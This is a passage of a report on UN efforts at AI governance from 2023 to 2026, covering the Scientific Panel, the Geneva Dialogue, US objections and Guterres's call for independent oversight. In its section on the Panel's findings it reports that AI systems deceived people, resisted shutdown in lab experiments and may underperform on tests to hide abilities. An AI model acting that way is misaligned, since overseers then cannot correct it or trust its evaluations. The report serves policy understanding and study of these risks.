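| A scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | A panel of 40 with one annual report, including thematic briefs if it wants them | The quarterly digests and a specific duty to report on new risks as they emerge |
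| A policy dialogue twice a year, at which governments could share information about serious AI incidents | A dialogue once a year, for up to two days | The second meeting and any mention of incidents |
| An AI standards exchange | Discussion of how different countries' approaches can fit together | The exchange |
| A network of centres offering training, computing power and data | Discussion of capacity gaps, and encouragement to UN agencies to help within their resources | The network |
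| A global fund for AI | Encouragement to donors to support the Panel and the Dialogue | The fund |
| A global framework for AI training data | Discussion of open data | The framework |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support from the Secretariat "within existing resources" | A dedicated office |
| No agency for now, but a watching brief on whether one is needed | Nothing | The watching brief |

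The omissions in the first, second and last rows matter most for the agency. The Advisory Body was willing to wait because it expected governments to get enough warning from regular research and incident reports. The Panel could still use a thematic brief to examine whether AI has crossed one of the three thresholds, but nobody has told it to, and the Dialogue has no procedure for sharing incidents.

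### The American refusal

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. The day before, the Security Council held another debate on AI, at which Yoshua Bengio, a prominent signatory of the extinction statement, was an invited speaker. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. According to the UN transcript, he also named "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he considered dangers to progress. He offered American AI exports and deals with individual countries as the alternative. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, noted a change of tone from the Council's first AI debate in 2023, when the United States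 promoted voluntary guidelines and did not attack the UN's role.

Taken literally, Kratsios's objection rules out an inspectorate but not the Panel or the Dialogue, because neither of those controls anything. The General Assembly could in principle create an agency over American objections, but its inspectors would have no access to the American companies that build many of the most capable systems. The United States repeated the objection that year in the Assembly's disarmament committee, calling efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

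China took the opposite position. Its vice foreign minister told the Council that the UN should play a central role in governing AI, and he welcomed both new bodies. He also complained of technological barriers and severed supply chains, much as China had in 2023. By then China had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and it promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. None of this support for cooperation and access committed China to opening its laboratories to inspectors.

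Russia had moved further since 2023. Its representative now warned that a race to develop AI without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, pose an "existential" threat to humanity, a word Washington now dismissed. Russia welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue, but it still thought the Security Council was the wrong place to discuss AI and insisted on respect for state sovereignty.

Developing countries generally welcomed the new bodies but wanted further action. Guyana called them a positive step and asked for robust regulation. Panama wanted an international regulatory framework with independent audits of AI systems. Sierra Leone asked for mechanisms to hold governments and companies to account, and complained that a few countries and firms had too much power over everyone else. Algeria was more concerned with access. Its foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of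 the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He also said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for military uses of AI.

These demands give some support to the Advisory Body's diagnosis that much of the world felt left out. They also help explain the Dialogue's broad agenda. For many participants, the urgent problem is having too little AI, which a body to restrain the most powerful systems would not address.

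### What Guterres said in 2024 and 2025

Guterres repeated the existential warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He referred to the "serious, even existential threats" of runaway climate change and of AI developed without guard rails, according to the United Nations' *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*. In 2023 he had attributed this judgement to AI's developers, but now he gave it as his own. The statement was still loose, because it used one phrase for two very different dangers and made the danger from AI depend on the absence of controls.

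He returned to the theme at Davos a year later. The United Nations (2025) summarised his speech as a warning of two existential dangers, climate change and unregulated AI. *At Davos, Guterres slams backsliding on climate commitments* (2025), the version republished by Global Issues, reports him as saying that nuclear war was no longer the only existential threat to humanity. Both are paraphrases, and the summary in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2025* (2025) uses "threats" without "existential". The 2024 speech is therefore better evidence that Guterres had adopted the warning himself.

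Guterres made more modest requests even as his language became stronger. At Davos in 2024, he asked for a global strategy and a framework for managing risk, according to ANSA's *Big Tech profits from AI with disregard for rights* (2024). The code of conduct for digital platforms, which he had promised before the Summit of the Future, appeared in June 2024 as the UN's Global Principles for Information Integrity, a set of voluntary recommendations.

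When the Advisory Body declined to recommend an agency that September, Guterres did not publicly argue for one. He called its proposals a "blueprint" and urged everyone to give them their "fullest consideration", according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. This was consistent with his position in 2023, when he made his support for an agency conditional on Member States taking the initiative, which they had not done. A year later, he presented the Dialogue as a way to align countries' rules and help build AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy".

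## The panel, the first dialogue and Guterres's renewed call for oversight in 2026

The agreement of August 2025 did not extend to the Panel's membership. In February 2026, the United States asked the General Assembly for a recorded vote on the 40 people Guterres had recommended. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 Member States did not vote.

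The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Since the Panel can only write reports, she was presumably more worried about what it might lead to. Ukraine supported the Panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. Paraguay's reason is not on record.

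American allies did not follow Washington. The European Union, speaking also for Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and others, welcomed the Panel. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China voted for the Panel, as did most developing countries, and wanted it to treat help for those countries as a "core issue".

The United States and China each have two nationals on the Panel, the most the resolution allows. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

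### What the Panel found

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. A full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) concentrated on general-purpose AI and covered seven areas, from science and the economy to security, human rights and the safety of children. The members described large benefits, such as AI screening of more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness. They did not try to cover every risk.

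They found that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some developers have held back models that exceeded a risk threshold, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

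The members also wrote that AI models are capable of "active deception", meaning systematically misleading people or other AI systems about what a model knows, plans or can do. In laboratory experiments, systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability by performing badly. This is a problem for any future inspectorate. Inspectors could count a company's chips to measure its computing power, but a model that can deceive them might pass a safety test without being safe.

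The Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. AI companies reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make later systems harder to control. Bengio told reporters that some people at the companies thought AI might take over the work of improving AI within 18 months to two years. He was agnostic himself but considered it plausible, and said the world was not ready.

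The executive summary's strongest warning is that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The members gave no probability, and the examples immediately after it are of people misusing AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, but we can infer little from it about how likely a catastrophe is. Likewise, the shutdown experiments show what AI systems can do in a laboratory, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

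The report represents a "broad consensus", though no member had to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The breadth of the panel makes its findings on control more credible, since 40 people from 37 countries and very different fields were unlikely to agree on an extreme position.

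The members described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. The Advisory Body had recognised the same difficulty in 2024, when it advised waiting before creating an agency. The Panel thought the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and pointed to better tests, monitoring of systems after release, and incident databases.

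The Panel's warning is more moderate than the extinction statement Guterres relayed in 2023, and much better supported. That statement was one sentence with no explanation, whereas the Panel described specific ways in which human control might fail and cited research to support them. The Panel's executive summary doesn't mention extinction or nuclear war, and only one of the two co-chairs, Ressa, spoke of risks "to our species" in the press release. The report therefore supports the concern Guterres himself raised at the 2023 briefing, the loss of human control, more than it supports the comparison with nuclear war.

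The Panel did not recommend what governments should do. At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why it had not called for an international body to examine models before their release. He said the question was a practical one because the US government had just restored access to two powerful models after withdrawing it. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its work. A reporter from Agence France-Presse objected that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the science without enough effect. Bengio replied that the Dialogue existed to discuss policy.

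Guterres was less restrained, telling governments "Do not wait" in his own remarks (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He argued that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome.

### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told the delegates that 193 nations were taking part, but 193 was the number invited. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the official figures as delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

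Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because every Member State could join the General Assembly's talks on the Panel and the Dialogue. He may have meant something closer to the Advisory Body's finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Even so, the Dialogue included many governments that earlier AI summits had left out.

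The meeting had four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Contributors had already disagreed during the preparations about which mattered most. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, such as companies and civil society, put safety first. This is a serious obstacle to an agency for AI safety, since only governments can create one.

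GDN Online noted beforehand that the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. It produced a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity
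- large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together

Hardly any government would object to these points. None of them mentions frontier AI, common tests or loss of control, although the Panel had presented its findings on all three to the same meeting. The Dialogue had no power to impose rules, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several experts saw a real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

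The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. China was putting much of its diplomatic effort into its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. At a conference in Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. The experts in the private discussion noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered few clear commitments. The United States was also gathering partners for Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Neither the Chinese organisation nor Pax Silica is designed to inspect the leading powers' AI systems.

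In Geneva, Guterres warned that AI was moving too fast, that a few companies and countries controlled it, and that machine-made lies had become as persuasive as the truth (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He did not use the word "existential" or mention an agency. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, a more technical request than any he had made in 2023. In Shanghai on 17 July, he said AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and "could also become one of its greatest risks" (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*).

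### From New York to Bridgetown

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017.

On 23 September 2026, Guterres told competitors in AI that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". The date comes from the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), which was published on Friday 25 September and says he spoke on Wednesday. As in 2023, he cited people who worked on the technology, saying nobody could ignore their concern that its development was "racing ahead of our understanding of the risks".

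According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged governments to slow AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. President Trump brought several executives together in September, and they signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to a Chinese-language report by Tan (2026) for Xinhua, China's state news agency. At the summit, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with credible, independent oversight, his most specific proposal since 2023.

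His timetable was a little ambiguous. The UN's news service quoted him calling on Member States to "begin discussions" on the framework, while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he wanted countries to develop it within a year. These accounts are compatible if talks start soon, but a year is very little time. The General Assembly needed eleven months just to settle the details of a panel and a dialogue that governments had already agreed to create.

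allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own report, lists six elements of the framework:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods for testing AI systems
- standards and safeguards that are clearly set out
- a minimum level of openness
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for countries that need it to apply the other five

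Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Governments had dropped a similar idea from the Dialogue's mandate in 2025.

### How the framework differs from the agency

In 2023, Guterres wanted a UN agency to reduce risks, run the monitoring arrangements that governments had agreed on, and share expertise with countries that lacked it. The framework's six elements include all of these tasks in some form, and both proposals depend on Member States.

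But a framework is a set of agreed commitments, without an organisation's budget and staff. The six elements leave open who would evaluate the models, whether companies would have to give evaluators access, and what would happen if a company or country refused. The Panel could not evaluate models under its present mandate. National AI safety institutes could perhaps test them and share the results without a new agency. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so independent evaluators would still need the consent of those two governments.

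In other respects the new proposal is more demanding. In 2023 Guterres offered governments several possible templates, including the IPCC, which only assesses research. Independent oversight of advanced models goes well beyond that. It is also closer to OpenAI's proposal for superintelligence, because it singles out the most capable systems. The framework also has a deadline, which the proposed agency never had.

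Guterres's view of the pace of AI had also changed. In June 2023 he doubted that pausing development would solve the problem. In Bridgetown he said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Since the Panel found that capabilities are already well ahead of safeguards, this would imply slowing down, though he did not propose a pause and said he did not want to stop innovation.

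He repeated the call in the Security Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he urged governments to use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on baselines for frontier AI and on ways to verify its risks. He said aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Aviation and nuclear energy are the fields of ICAO and the IAEA, but he now cited them to argue for holding companies accountable, not for a UN agency modelled on those bodies.

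### Responses to the call

The response in Bridgetown was friendly but did not settle who would oversee AI. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. As in Geneva, participants agreed more easily on helping poorer countries use AI than on restraining the countries and companies that build it.

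Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more control for the countries that buy AI. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be a condition of sale. She also agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A small country could put such terms into its contracts without waiting for a global agreement. However, a kill switch on the systems it bought would not protect it from systems that others used against it.

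In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued for a stronger incentive, under which companies would have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in the signatories' markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. His proposal resembles the earlier ones to enforce AI standards through trade. It could work without a UN agency if the markets were large enough, but it would again divide countries into members and outsiders.

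Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also wanted AI to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, had argued in September that governments already had what they needed to begin, writing in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap was "already in our hands" (Finlay, 2026).

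Xinhua's report on the summit names no government that accepted the one-year deadline. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarised in July had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, and suggested incidents involving openly published models as one place to start. The framework is also unlikely to achieve much without such cooperation.

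### The treaty on autonomous weapons

In 2023 Guterres recommended a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have almost certainly missed that deadline, since on 24 November 2026 he was still asking the Security Council for the urgent launch of negotiations. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said, as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

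Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block formal negotiations. Countries with the most to lose from new limits have little incentive to agree to them quickly. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. One of the two, the United States, was revising its own rules instead. In June Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and told officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limited how the government used their products.

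The Panel and the Dialogue cannot take up the problem because their mandates exclude military AI. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for the treaty and for the framework that Guterres wants governments to develop by November 2027.
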